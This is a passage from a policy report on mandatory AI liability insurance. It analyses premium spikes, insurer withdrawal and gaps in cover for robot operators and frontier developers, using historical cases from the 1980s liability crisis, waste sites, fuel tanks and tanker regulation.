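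Insurers charge extra for new risks because the chance of a loss is uncertain. An insurer that puts that chance between 1% and 5% may charge as if it were close to 5%, and a single incident or court ruling can move the whole range. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* expects early AI premiums to be volatile for this reason. It also expects the market to "snap back", with higher prices, new exclusions and less capacity, after one fault causes losses for many customers at once.

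Insurers buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance, and pass its price on to their customers. Time's *Sorry, Your Policy Is Canceled* reports that foreign reinsurers cut back sharply or left the American market before the crisis, leaving American insurers to absorb the losses alone. That probably contributed to the steep rise in the price of excess policies, since high limits depend most on reinsurance. A mandate for $1 billion of cover would depend on it even more.

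### Did tort law cause the crisis?

The main rival to the capital theory is that tort law caused the spike. The US Department of Justice pointed to a decade of growth in lawsuits and damages, including average yearly increases of more than 15% in personal injury awards. The legal scholar George Priest agreed that tort law was the cause but found this explanation inadequate. *Toward a Tax-Based Explanation of the Liability Insurance Crisis* (Logue, 1996) recounts his objection that claims and awards had grown far less than premiums, some of which had multiplied within months.

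Priest himself argued that wider liability had driven safer firms out of insurance pools, which raised premiums for the firms that stayed. Suppose three firms have expected claims of $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000 a year, and an insurer that cannot tell them apart charges each the average, $30,000. The safest firm leaves and bears its own risk. The average for the other two is $40,000, so the next safest leaves too, and the last firm pays $60,000. Its premium has doubled although no firm has become more dangerous. This could explain a sudden jump in premiums after a gradual change in the law.

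The evidence on the 1984–86 premium spike favours rising claims forecasts over scarce capital as the main cause, though it doesn't exclude either. Cummins and Danzon divided premiums, after expenses and dividends to policyholders, by the present value of expected losses. If scarce capital had been the main cause, this ratio should have been unusually high in 1985 and 1986, but it was only slightly above its level in the early and late 1980s. They attribute most of the premium increase to higher expected losses, a return to normal margins after a price war, and changes in interest rates. They also report that Winter's evidence supported the capital theory for cycles before 1980 but not for this crisis, and that Gron's evidence supported it for insurance that pays claims quickly but not for general liability.

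Logue adds a reason to distrust insurers' loss forecasts. Congress was about to cut corporate tax rates and make insurers' deductions for future claims less generous, so insurers had an incentive to record large expected losses while they could still deduct them in full at 46%. But Cummins and Danzon found that actual payments had caught up with the forecasts by 1987–88, which suggests that insurers had not simply invented them. Other critics alleged collusion, but Logue doesn't think that collusion, tort law or lost capital fully explains the timing of the spike.

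A mandate would block much of the unravelling that Priest described, because safe firms could not drop their insurance unless the law let them use their own assets or a captive. They would instead go on subsidising the dangerous firms. But a mandate would make a shortage of capital worse. Cagle and Harrington (1995), in *Insurance supply with capacity constraints and endogenous insolvency risk*, modelled what happens after insurers lose capital. As Cummins and Danzon summarise the result, prices rise more when customers do not cut their purchases in response. Under a mandate, customers could not make those cuts.

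### A price for $1 billion of cover

A simple formula separates the effect of risk from the effect of capital:

premium = expected loss + cost of capital × limit

The cost of capital is the yearly return investors demand for putting their money at risk, on top of what it earns in safe investments in the meantime. For example, a policy might have a $1 billion limit, a 1% chance each year of a loss that uses the whole limit, and a 10% cost of capital. The expected loss would be $10 million and the capital would cost $100 million, so the premium would be $110 million, or 11% of the limit. That is slightly above the 6–10% that Trout heard from insurers for smaller AI policies.

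The formula leaves out the insurer's expenses. It also assumes no diversification, so the insurer must hold the entire $1 billion for this customer. An insurer with many unrelated risks can hold much less for each, because they are unlikely to produce large claims at the same time. The last column below assumes such an insurer holds a fifth of the limit.

| Change | Premium, full limit held | Premium, one-fifth held |
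|---|---|---|
| None | $110 million | $30 million |
| Chance of loss rises to 3% | $130 million | $50 million |
| Cost of capital rises to 20% | $210 million | $50 million |
| Both | $230 million | $70 million |

If the insurer cannot diversify, tripling the danger adds $20 million to the premium, while doubling the cost of capital adds $100 million. If it can diversify, the two changes have the same effect. A mandate for a few developers with correlated risks is closer to the case without diversification, so its premiums would depend heavily on capital market conditions.

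The table also shows that halving the original 1% risk saves the developer $5 million a year, whether capital costs 10% or 20%. The spike adds $100 million to the developer's bill without increasing the discount for reducing risk.

These are mild shocks by historical standards. If the premium rose by 214%, as it did for the median excess policy in GAO's survey, it would reach about $345 million.

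### The small European operator

Suppose a company with €2 million in yearly revenue runs delivery robots in a European city. The European Parliament's 2020 draft would require €3 million of cover, the sum of its two ceilings. The policy costs €60,000 a year, or 3% of revenue, but in a hard market the price rises to €300,000, or 15%.

If the company made a profit of €200,000 before the increase, it now loses €40,000. Charging customers 12% more would cover the extra cost if none of them left. But some competitors deliver with human couriers, who need no such policy, so the owners would probably bear most of the increase at first. If the higher premium lasted, they could replace the robots with couriers in vans. That would make the streets safer only if the vans injured fewer people than the robots, which nobody can tell from the premium.

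The increase is severe but plausible. Applying GAO's median increase for small businesses would raise the premium to only €68,400, which the company could easily pay. A drafter should test both increases, because the smaller one represents an ordinary hard market and the larger one represents what can happen when insurers come to fear a small group of firms.

The draft fixes the amount of cover, so the company cannot save money by buying less, but it could save a great deal by merging with other operators. Assume €30,000 of the premium pays for expected losses, at a 1% chance of a full €3 million loss, and the whole increase comes from the cost of capital. Ten separate companies would pay €3 million between them. If they merged and bought one policy with a yearly limit of €3 million, they would pay about €290,000 for expected losses and €270,000 for capital, a total of roughly €560,000, or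 2.8% of their combined revenue.

Most of that saving comes from reducing the compensation available to victims. Ten policies can pay for ten serious accidents in a year, while the merged company's single policy is used up after one. The draft sets no minimum yearly limit, so a regulator might have to accept that policy. Larger firms would then benefit during a spike from carrying less insurance per robot.

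Moving within the EU would not help, because the regulation would apply in every member state. Leaving the EU would be hard, because the robots must be where the customers are. An operator of a purely digital system could more easily serve Europeans from abroad, where a national authority would struggle to check its insurance policy.

### The frontier developer

For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the $1 billion policy costs 1.1% of revenue at first and 2.1% after the cost of capital doubles. Such a company pays and passes some of the cost to its customers. It resembles the large organisations in GAO's survey, whose insurance costs also doubled without endangering them. A developer with $300 million in revenue would pay 37% of it before the spike and 70% after. Its investors might cover the bill for a year or two. If they refused, the developer could sell itself to a larger company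 that already had a policy, or stop frontier work.

A spike could therefore reduce the number of independent developers without making the remaining ones more careful. Trout's requirement of $2 billion would double every figure, to between $220 million and $420 million a year under the same assumptions. Most of the few leading companies he has in mind could afford that.

Weil proposes that insurers reassess a developer when it starts a new frontier training run. If premiums have spiked since the developer bought its policy, it has a reason to postpone the run and keep selling its current model. The delay is useful if the new model would be more dangerous than the current one, but it could also hold back a safer model.

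Whether developers would move depends on what triggers the duty. A company can train a model in another country and still sell it to Americans, so a duty tied to the place of training would be easy to avoid. If the duty applied to anyone offering a frontier model in the United States, a developer could avoid it only by giving up the American market, which would cost a large developer far more than $210 million a year.

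### Is a priced-out firm a sign of success?

If a developer has to slow down or change direction because it can't afford its premium, Weil considers that "the system working". In his view, a premium that high means the activity costs society more than it is worth. His reasoning relies on competition between insurers to keep premiums accurate, since an insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the customer if it charges too much.

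A developer's frontier work might be worth $120 million a year after all costs except insurance. The developer goes ahead at a premium of $110 million. If tests then reveal that the chance of a $1 billion loss is 3%, the premium rises to $130 million and the developer stops, which is the outcome Weil wants. The developer can also fix the fault and ask for a lower premium.

If the risk instead stays at 1% but the cost of capital doubles because insurers have lost money on hurricanes, the premium is $210 million and the same developer stops. Its work is no more dangerous than the year before, and even eliminating the risk would lower the premium only to $200 million. Competition doesn't correct the price, because every insurer is short of capital.

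Weil could reply that scarce capital is a real cost, because capital used to insure an AI developer can't also insure houses in Florida. If the developer's work isn't worth that cost, perhaps the capital should go to the houses. This is a fair point about how insurers should use their capital, but it doesn't show that the developer should stop. If it stops, the public loses work worth $120 million to avoid an expected harm of $10 million. If the developer could guarantee payment in some other way for a year, both the public and potential victims would be better off.

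Even the developer with the 3% risk stops partly because of the coverage limit the legislature chose. Only $30 million of its premium reflects expected harm. The other $100 million is the cost of keeping $1 billion available for claims, as that limit requires. Weil's argument is strongest when expected losses make up most of the premium, as they do in car insurance, and it gets weaker as the required limit rises.

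Weil wants insurers to charge more when they can't tell how dangerous a system is, so that developers have a reason to be open. This works if a developer can lower its premium by allowing more tests, but not if the uncertainty comes from an unsettled point of law or an accident at another company, which the developer's openness wouldn't resolve.

The argument is also weak in soft markets. Before the 1980s crisis, insurers cut prices to win business and relied on investment income to cover the shortfall. A reckless firm could afford its premium in those years, but that was not evidence that its activities were worth the risk.

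### How a regulator could tell the difference

A regulator can start with the ratio of the premium to the expected loss, which Cummins and Danzon used, and then look for other signs. In the $1 billion example, the ratio is 11. It falls to about 4 if the risk triples and rises to 21 if the cost of capital doubles.

| What to check | If the risk has risen | If capital is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Premium divided by expected loss | Steady or falling | Rising |
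| Premiums for unrelated risks | Little change | Rising too |
| Increases for different developers | Largest for the riskiest | Similar for all with the same limit |
| Insurers' surplus | Steady | Falling |
| Price of reinsurance for other risks | Steady | Rising |

The signs may conflict, as they did in 1984–86. Insurers had lost surplus and reinsurers had withdrawn, which suggested that capital was scarce. But premiums rose much faster for general liability insurance than for car and home insurance, and the ratio of premiums to expected losses stayed near normal, so higher forecasts of losses probably mattered more. A regulator who looked only at insurers' balance sheets could have wrongly concluded that scarce capital was the main cause.

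For AI, estimating the expected loss is the hardest part. There are few past claims to work from, and insurers asking for higher prices have reasons to exaggerate it. The regulator would need a second estimate from someone who doesn't sell insurance, and should check each year whether claim payments are catching up with forecasts.

Weil argues that the government could set minimum cover and check insurers' solvency without judging which models are safe, which is one of the attractions of his plan. That may be enough in normal years, but an authority that can't judge the risk can't tell whether a premium spike reflects a rise in it. His requirement that insurers disclose their risk assessments would help. A statute could also make them break each premium down into expected losses, capital, reinsurance and expenses.

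Suppose a developer's premium rises from $110 million to $230 million, and the insurer's figures show that $20 million of the increase comes from higher risk and $100 million from more expensive capital. The developer should keep paying the $20 million, because it can reduce that part by being safer. Any relief, such as phasing in the required limit more slowly, should be worth no more than the other $100 million and should end when capital becomes cheaper.

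## Testing a proposal against the disappearance of cover

A firm that receives a very high quote can still decide whether to pay it. But if its insurer declines to renew and no other insurer will quote, the firm cannot buy cover at all. Most of the AI proposals make no provision for that.

### Five ways out for a firm without cover

Suppose the delivery robot company with €2 million in revenue has a policy that ends on 31 December. In October its insurer writes that it is leaving the AI market. In November the company's broker approaches other insurers, which decline or do not answer. On 1 January the company is in breach of the 2020 draft regulation, and it remains strictly liable for any harm its robots cause.

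The company can park the robots. It spends €1.8 million a year, and if two-thirds of that spending continues while they are parked, it loses €100,000 a month, which would use up last year's profit of €200,000 by the end of February.

A company that loses its cover can carry on unlawfully. The European Parliament named no authority to check policies and set no penalty, so nobody might notice until an accident. If the company owns €500,000 and has a 1% chance a year of causing a €3 million loss, operating uninsured costs its owners an expected €5,000 a year. Owners who care only about money will prefer that to losing €100,000 a month by stopping. After an accident, the victims would share €500,000. Customers may be stricter than the state. CSIS points out that business customers routinely refuse suppliers who cannot prove they are insured.

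Moving abroad would not help, because the robots must stay near their customers. The company could rely on its own money if a court accepted that money as a "voluntary corporate insurance fund", but the company would need €3 million, six times what it owns.

Finally, the company can wait for the Commission to remove delivery robots from the high-risk list, though a shortage of insurance is not a valid ground for doing so. Even if the Commission interpreted the rule loosely and acted on 1 January, the change would not take effect until July. By then, a company with parked robots would have lost €600,000, more than it owns.

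The frontier developer with $10 billion in revenue has better options. Suppose a US statute requires it to hold $1 billion of cover and, like Weil's outline, has no provision for every insurer withdrawing. The developer might not know which activities it had to stop. Ending sales of its current models would cost it more than $800 million in revenue a month, while postponing a training run would cost little at first. The insurance policy Weil proposes would cover all of a developer's operations, so losing it would presumably put all of them in breach.

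This developer would also have a good chance of getting the duty suspended, because its customers would all lose their tools on the same day and complain to Congress together. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that comes from expecting a government rescue. Expecting a suspension could have a similar effect, since developers that counted on one would have less reason to satisfy their insurers.

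### A valid certificate without the cover

The robot company may never have to choose between these options. Another insurer might offer it a €3 million general liability policy for €10,000, with an endorsement that excludes harm from AI. The company would get a certificate to show its customers, and the insurer would collect a premium without taking on the risk that made other insurers withdraw. The robots would keep running without cover for harm from AI, while official figures would show full compliance.

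Whether that policy is lawful depends on the word "adequate". Article 4 requires insurance to cover the "operations of that AI-system", so a court would probably reject a policy that excludes AI altogether. A narrower exclusion, such as one for accidents that happen after someone hacks a robot, is harder to judge. The operator may still be liable for those accidents, unless a court treats the hack as force majeure. But Article 4 measures adequacy against the amounts and extent of compensation, and the rules on extent concern which costs a victim can recover, such as medical treatment and lost earnings, not what caused the accident. An operator could therefore argue that a €3 million policy is adequate despite the exclusion. The victim could reply that a policy that pays nothing after a hack does not adequately cover any amount of compensation. The victim has the better argument, but nobody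 buying the policy could be sure that a court would accept it.

Winning that argument might not produce any money. If the cover was inadequate, the operator broke the law, but the insurer does not automatically owe compensation for something it excluded. The legal scholar Robert Koch explains in *Compulsory Insurance* (2012) that EU car insurance law, by contrast, voids some exclusions when a victim claims, including those for unlicensed drivers and for cars that break technical safety rules. Trout notes that courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour. That could help some AI claims succeed, but courts have little room to do this when an exclusion is clearly worded.

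A frontier developer's insurance certificate could be just as misleading. Insurers usually exclude failures of critical infrastructure, so a developer might hold $1 billion of insurance and have no cover if its model shut down a power grid, which is the kind of disaster a frontier mandate is meant to address.

A policy's dates can remove cover as effectively as its exclusions. Some claims-made policies have a retroactive date that is the same as their start date, according to *How Insurance Companies Try to Use Past Events to Defeat Coverage*, an article from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Suppose the robot company buys one such policy for 2030 and another for 2031. A robot injures someone in November 2030, and the victim claims in February 2031. The first policy has expired and the second covers only harm from January 2031 onwards, so the company has no cover for the accident despite holding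 a policy throughout.

Koch considers supervision essential to compulsory insurance. Insurers should certify that a policy meets the legal requirements and notify the authorities when it ends. Parliament's draft requires neither. Even with such notification, the authorities would not learn of an exclusion that the insurer adds at renewal, because the policy continues. The insurer and the broker know about the exclusion, but neither has to report it, and the insured company may not have read the endorsement. The first outsider to find out would probably be a victim whose claim the insurer rejects.

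### A claim 15 years after the accident

In March 2030 a robot hits a four-year-old girl. She sues in 2045, when she is 19, and a court awards her €1.5 million. Her claim is in time, because Parliament's draft allows 30 years for injuries. The company had bought yearly claims-made policies for 2030, 2031 and 2032, paying €180,000 in total premiums, and then its insurer left the market.

| What happened after the accident | Who owes the €1.5 million in 2045 |
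|---|---|
| The company reported the accident in 2030, and the policy accepts notice of possible claims | The 2030 insurer |
| No report, but the company's 2045 policy has a retroactive date of January 2030 | The 2045 insurer |
| No report, and the 2045 policy has a retroactive date of January 2033 | The company |
| No report, and the company bought five more years to report claims when its insurer left | The company, because the extension ended in 2037 |
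| No report, and the company closed in 2033 | Nobody, unless another operator is liable |

*If the 2030 policy had been an occurrence policy, the 2030 insurer would owe the money in every row.*

The first row is realistic for street accidents, because a careful company would report a collision with a child straight away. It is much less realistic for harm that nobody notices. A model that recommends the wrong dose of a drug could injure patients for years before anyone connected the injuries with it, and until then the developer could not report them.

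The extension in the fourth row is "tail" cover. Besides expiring, it has a single policy limit that must last for the whole period, a weakness described in Insurance Journal's *Subtle Problems with Extended Reporting Coverage* (2023). Even if the extension lasted until 2045, two other victims with large claims could use up the €3 million before the girl sued.

Switching to a better kind of policy can also leave a gap. IRMI's *The Claims-Made CGL Policy*, a guide for insurance buyers, warns that this happens when an occurrence policy replaces a claims-made policy. If the robot company switched in 2033, the new policy would pay only for harm from 2033 onwards, and the old one would no longer accept claims, even for earlier harm.

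The validity of a claims-made policy can depend on the country. Clyde & Co's *Italian claims-made principle* (2024) recounts that Italian law treated such policies as void until 2005, because the civil code assumes that insurance covers losses during the policy period. The debate there has since moved to retroactive dates and reporting periods. An EU regulation that required only "adequate" insurance would leave these questions to national law, so the same policy could protect victims in one member state but not in another.

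Insurers may not accept a period as long as 30 years. Some nuclear liability conventions use the same period for injuries, and the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* calls it "commercially uninsurable" for the additional catastrophe cover it discusses. The association represents the nuclear industry, which would pay for longer cover. What insurers will cover can also change. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear insurers provide 'certainty' to support decarbonisation* reports that the British nuclear insurance pool became able to cover every new kind of damage in the revised Paris Convention, with a limit of €700 million rising to €1.2 billion.

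Some governments cover nuclear risks that private insurers will not. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2024) keeps a table of the financial security states provide for uninsurable nuclear risks, with a column for injury claims made 10 to 30 years after an accident. France, for instance, guarantees its public reinsurer in case private cover is unavailable or insufficient. Parliament's draft has a similarly long claim period but no such guarantee.

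### Cancellation and insolvency

Commercial policies also commonly let an insurer cancel before the policy year ends if it gives notice, often 30 days, though local law may restrict the reasons for cancelling. The robot company would then have a month to find a replacement instead of the three months in the earlier example. If the policy was claims-made, cancellation would also end cover for past accidents that nobody had yet claimed for or reported.

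If the insurer becomes insolvent, the company can be in breach through no fault of its own. Victims with pending claims join the insurer's other creditors, and even an occurrence policy may be worth little. Every entry in the table that names an insurer depends on that insurer still being able to pay in 2045. Compulsory insurance schemes often include a guarantee fund for such cases, according to Koch, but Parliament's draft does not.

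Trout would require insurers to have a high financial strength rating, which reduces the danger of insolvency, but a rating in 2030 cannot guarantee that an insurer will be solvent in 2045. His preferred arrangement also concentrates the risk, because one mutual or pool would probably insure the whole frontier industry. If one developer's disaster exhausted the shared funds, every other developer would lose its cover at the same time.

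### Hospitals, released models and smaller rivals

A sudden stop also harms people outside the firm. Suppose a hospital receives 200 scans a day, and its radiologists can read them all with help from a frontier model but only 120 without it. If the developer has to switch the model off, the hospital will have a backlog of 2,400 scans after 30 days. Some patients will be diagnosed too late, and a legislature weighing a forced stop should count them alongside the people the stop would protect.

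The hospital would probably recover little from the developer. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to a business customer to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and that other developers offer comparable terms. The same limit would apply if the developer kept operating without insurance and the model contributed to a patient's injury. A hospital that paid $500,000 a year could recover at most $500,000, however much it owed the patient. The patient, who has not signed that contract, might be able to sue the developer directly, but the developer would have no insurer to pay the claim.

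A forced stop does even less to prevent harm from a model whose weights the developer has published. The robot company can prevent further injuries by parking its robots, but people who have downloaded a model can keep running it whether or not its developer is insured. Closing the developer prevents none of the harm from those copies and cuts off the revenue that might have compensated the victims.

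Ordinary liability policies also fit this situation badly. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in June, its insurer declines to renew in December, and someone uses the model to attack a hospital's computers the following March. A claims-made policy will not pay, because the claim comes after the policy has ended. An occurrence policy will not pay either. The developer published the weights during the policy year, but coverage usually depends on the date of the harm, as IRMI's *Claims-Made Policies Timing Is Everything* explains.

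Under Parliament's draft, the developer might not have needed insurance for those copies. To count as a backend operator, a developer must continuously provide data and essential support, so one that published a model and then stopped supporting it would probably not qualify. The duty to insure would fall on each firm that ran a copy in a high-risk system, and a withdrawal by insurers could put thousands of them in breach.

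A shortage would also favour rich developers over small ones. If the law accepted a firm's own assets in place of insurance, the developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would have to set aside a tenth of a year's revenue to replace its $1 billion policy, while one with $300 million would have to set aside more than three years' worth. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored setting up captive insurers. Trout warns that if captives satisfied a mandate, the largest firms would use them and the rest of the industry would be left "out in the cold".

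A small developer's high valuation would not solve the problem. Trout points out that a start-up's assets are mostly algorithms, brand and staff, which may be worth little in a bankruptcy. If a regulator accepted these assets as security, they would be likely to lose their value just when victims needed them. Requiring outside insurance from everyone would treat large and small firms alike, but every firm would have to stop when insurers left. The large firms could survive the wait and might gain from it by hiring their rivals' engineers.

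### Should insurers decide what may operate?

One view is that forcing a business to stop an activity when insurers withdraw amounts to a ban imposed by companies nobody elected. CSIS argues that for many businesses, and perhaps most, an activity they cannot insure is "effectively prohibited". It adds that US state regulators monitor insurers' solvency and protect their customers but do not generally direct which risks insurers take.

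CSIS gives two examples from shipping. In 2012, US and European sanctions cut off most tankers carrying Iranian oil from liability insurance, which nearly all major oil ports require, and Iran's exports fell sharply. In March 2026, insurers withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz while Iran was using missiles, drones and mines to close it. The loss of insurance kept ships away in both cases, but insurers were responding to greater danger only in the second.

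CSIS's description is an exaggeration for firms with no duty to insure. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet and stayed in business. A mandate would make the description true, because an uninsured firm would be breaking the law however much money it had.

Calling the stop an unjustified ban assumes that insurers have left for reasons other than danger, and that the activity is worth more than the harm it causes. The first assumption has some support. Trout notes that insurability is highly subjective and depends heavily on insurers' appetite for risk. Faure warns that what insurers tell governments about insurability does not always match their actual capacity. The second assumption needs evidence about the AI system itself, which an insurer's departure does not provide.

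The opposite view extends Weil's argument about unaffordable premiums. If insurers, whose business is pricing risk, will not cover this risk at any price, perhaps a firm should not impose it on strangers. That conclusion follows only if insurers understand the technology, are free to charge what they like and have enough capital to provide the required amount of cover.

The condition about capital fails when the required limit is very high. Trout expects cover to become unavailable somewhere above $500 million, so insurers would probably refuse a $1 billion policy to careful and reckless developers alike, and their refusals would not help a regulator tell the two apart. A refusal is also less informative than a price, because the insurer could think the chance of disaster is 30% or have no idea what it is.

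A stronger case for a halt does not depend on insurers' judgement. A firm that cannot pay for the harm it may cause makes strangers carry part of its risk without their consent, which is unfair even if the risk is small. On this argument, the robot company with €500,000 should stop until someone guarantees its debts, but a developer that can set aside $1 billion of its own has met the condition and may continue. Koch instead writes that where cover is unavailable or unaffordable, a legislature can introduce only a public scheme, not private compulsory insurance.

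A regulator could learn more about a refusal by asking the same insurers whether they would sell a smaller limit. If they would sell a developer $300 million of cover but not $1 billion, the amount is the obstacle, and a halt would be hard to justify on safety grounds. If they refused that developer even $10 million while insuring its competitors, the regulator would have good reason to suspect a problem with that developer. If they refused $10 million to every developer, they might think the technology is dangerous or be unable to assess it, and the regulator would need its own safety evidence before deciding which developers should stop.

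## What happened when earlier mandates lost their insurers

When firms in other industries could not buy the insurance the law required, some regulators made them stop operating. Others gave them more time, exempted them, accepted other kinds of proof or supplied the cover with public money. Seven cases are documented well enough to compare, though some are much more relevant to drafting AI liability law than others.

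### The waste sites that lost their licence in 1985

In 1982 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began requiring firms that ran hazardous-waste sites to prove they could pay the people they harmed. Each firm needed cover of $1 million per accident and $2 million a year for sudden pollution, such as from an explosion. Firms that put waste in the ground also needed $3 million per accident and $6 million a year for gradual leaks. Firms could meet these requirements by buying insurance or passing a financial test based on their own assets.

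These terms were better drafted than those of most AI proposals. EPA's *Standards Applicable to Owners and Operators of Hazardous Waste Treatment* (1985) explains that legal costs did not count towards the limits, and that the insurer had to pay the deductible to victims and then recover it from the firm. EPA had planned to drop the insurance requirement in 1981 but kept it after comments from the public, industry and insurers showed wide support, though this support did not oblige any insurer to keep selling coverage.

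In 1984 Congress required land disposal sites awaiting a permanent permit to certify by 8 November 1985 that they met both the financial and the groundwater monitoring rules, or stop accepting waste. The insurance market shrank as the deadline approached. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988) gives figures from a survey of site operators.

| Cover for gradual pollution | 1984 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 19 | 12 |
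| Policies | 76 | 17 |
| Total yearly cover | $1.4 billion | $212 million |
| Median price per $1,000 of cover | $2.70 | $13.17 |

At the 1986 price, the required $6 million in coverage would have cost about $79,000 a year, compared with about $16,000 two years earlier. Many firms could have paid that, but few could find an insurer willing to sell them the coverage. One insurer wrote 20 of these policies in 1985 and one in 1986, and other insurers took on four of the 19 it dropped.

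Insurers blamed the courts and Congress. Some judges had made them pay for gradual leaks under policies meant to cover only sudden accidents. Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up the worst waste sites, could make one firm pay for pollution that others had caused decades earlier. A leading London reinsurance pool stopped accepting pollution risks in January 1984, and others followed. GAO thought the industry's falling profits had also contributed, but it could not tell whether the fear of claims was justified. The median payment on 200 claims that insurers closed in 1985 was only $5,000, but more than 11,900 claims were still open.

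EPA asked for comments on the insurance shortage 11 weeks before the deadline. It was considering keeping the rules, lowering the limits, accepting other forms of security, granting waivers or suspending the requirement to insure. It intended to choose by 8 November, but it did not start accepting a parent company's guarantee until 1986, and it did not add letters of credit, surety bonds and trust funds until September 1988. Relaxing EPA's rules would not have helped every site, because most states that ran their own programmes had equivalent rules. An American AI developer could face the same difficulty if both Congress and a state required it to insure.

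Of the 1,538 land disposal sites, 543 certified on time and 995 lost the right to operate, according to GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1987). Nobody recorded how many of the 995 failed to certify because of insurance. The closest evidence comes from the later survey, which asked companies that had left the business since 1982 to rate their reasons from 0 (not important) to 2 (very important).

| Reason for leaving | Smaller companies | Larger companies |
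|---|---|---|
| Could not find insurance | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Regulation under the 1976 waste law | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Could not afford the premium | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Groundwater monitoring | 0.6 | 0.7 |

*Smaller companies had yearly sales of $50 million or less.*

Insurance therefore mattered much more than groundwater rules to smaller companies, but not to larger ones. It is less clear how many sites would have stayed open with insurance. Smaller companies left at about the same rate as larger ones, so some might have closed anyway. The survey may also have missed many firms that closed, because only about a third of its sites had left the business, while nearly two-thirds of sites nationally lost the right to operate.

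Most firms that carried on did so by passing the financial test. Eight companies, with 27 sites, used "fronting" policies, whose deductible equalled the limit. The insurer promised to pay victims but usually held a letter of credit from the company for the same amount. Victims could still count on a payment, but the insurer had little reason to check the site because so little of its own money was at risk.

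EPA enforced the deadline unevenly. By November 1986 it had identified 85 sites that had certified wrongly or were operating illegally, and had acted to close 33 of them. A site that stopped taking waste remained dangerous until its owner sealed it. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1992) reports that only 257 of the more than 800 sites due to close had done so by October 1991. Some owners had gone bankrupt. GAO's *Limited Progress in Closing and Cleaning Up Contaminated Facilities* (1991) found that 22 sites had moved to Superfund, where the average clean-up cost about $26 million. Injured people had to sue in state courts and generally found it hard to get compensation, according to GAO's *Issues Surrounding Insurance Availability* (1987).

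Pollution insurance did not recover quickly. In a later survey, GAO found that most waste companies that looked for it in 1991 still had difficulty getting it.

This case resembles AI in several ways. Insurers had few past claims to go on, distrusted how courts read their exclusions and depended on nervous reinsurers. The ARCH Act would add the joint liability that these insurers complained about. Closing a waste site left the waste in the ground, much as closing a developer would leave its published models in use. The main difference is scale, as the largest required limit was only $6 million a year. If insurers would not supply that much for a poorly understood risk, it is hard to be confident that they would keep supplying $2 billion for AI.

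### Fuel tanks got more time and public money

EPA was more lenient in the next insurance shortage. Congress had told it to require owners of underground petrol tanks, many of them small filling stations, to show that they could pay for leaks. In July 1987 only one substantial insurer covered tanks, and at least six others had left the market, according to GAO's *Superfund* (1988). GAO's *Availability of Insurance for Petroleum Underground Storage Tanks* reported that insurers covered about 15% of tanks, with limits of at most $2 million. EPA had proposed that owners show they could pay $1 million to $6 million.

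EPA phased in the coverage requirement by the size of the owner. According to GAO's *Ability of Underground Petroleum Storage Tank Owners to Comply* (1989), it refused to postpone the deadlines for larger firms, which it thought could insure themselves or use state funds. It gave two categories of smaller owners another year. In *Sponsor Statement*, Curt Menard asked for at least one more year for Alaskan owners with 12 tanks or fewer, who had to find $1 million of cover by October 1991. He wrote that most could not comply and would face fines of up to $10,000 a day.

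The statute, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also lets EPA suspend enforcement for one class of tanks or in one state. The European Parliament's 2020 draft for AI has no similar provision. EPA also gave informal relief. GAO found in 1990 that EPA would not formally defer enforcement for large and medium-sized firms, but was not using its full powers to find and punish violations. This was arguably unfair to firms that had paid for cover on time.

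During the delay, states set up funds that served much the same purpose as insurance. By 1990 EPA had given final or conditional approval to 23 of them. About 15 providers were selling tank insurance by then, but GAO expected many small firms to depend on the state funds because the firms were unlikely to qualify for a policy.

The funds allowed filling stations to stay open and gave their neighbours some protection, but they became a lasting public commitment. GAO's *Leaking Underground Storage Tanks* (2007) found that states were limiting clean-ups to the money available, and recommended that EPA ensure that the funds provided reliable cover. States expected known leaks to cost $12 billion in public money, according to CSP Daily News. That figure includes the cost of leaks from tanks with no owner able to pay, so the insurance shortage did not cause all of it.

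Tank owners resemble the businesses that would operate AI systems under Parliament's draft, since both groups are numerous and mostly small, and the members of each use similar equipment. But EPA's rules also required leak detectors and better tanks, which probably made the risk easier to insure. Experts don't yet agree on equivalent safeguards for AI, so insurers might know little more at the end of a postponement than at the start.

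### Tanker insurers objected to one clause

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required shipowners to hold a certificate showing they could pay for a spill in American waters. Most ships had liability cover from P&I clubs, mutual insurers owned by shipowners. The Coast Guard's July 1994 rule required the insurer behind a certificate to act as guarantor, and the clubs refused, as Marine Link's *OPA 90 UPDATE* reports. West of England P&I Club told its members in *OPA 90* (1994) that it would not expose itself to direct claims from pollution victims.

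Tankers had until 28 December 1994 to comply. Several groups tried to set up companies that would give the guarantee instead, but six days before the deadline only two were ready, according to The Royal Gazette's *Full steam ahead for Bermuda pair Shoreline and First Line*. Garfield's *Letters of credit sunk OPAClub* (1994) reported that a third scheme had collapsed that month because owners could not or would not obtain the bank letters of credit it required.

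Two sellers were enough to avoid a shutdown. Shoreline later told James Brewer of Lloyd's List that the "train wreck" expected in December 1994 never happened. Shoreline was describing its own success, but a halt in tanker traffic to the United States would have been hard to hide. According to UK P&I Club's *Circular 4/98* (1998), the managers of three of the clubs helped create another guarantor in November 1996. Shipowners kept trading, and pollution victims could claim directly from a guarantor.

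This case is weak evidence that demand creates supply, though supporters of an AI mandate could cite it as proof. Shipping already had a large mutual insurance system, and the clubs were leaving because they objected to a legal term, not because they could not estimate the damage from a spill. Owners also had more than three years' warning, because the Coast Guard had proposed almost the same rule in September 1991.

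The case is more useful to a drafter who wants people harmed by AI to be able to claim directly from the insurer. Some insurers may refuse a clause giving them that right, even when they are willing to cover the risk. If the law allowed a separate company to give the guarantee, victims would keep the right without depending on those insurers.

### Airlines had seven days

Before September 2001, airlines added third-party cover for war and terrorism to their main policies for about two cents a passenger, according to FlightGlobal. The policies let insurers cancel this cover at seven days' notice, and most of the major insurers did so on 17 September, six days after the attacks on New York and Washington.

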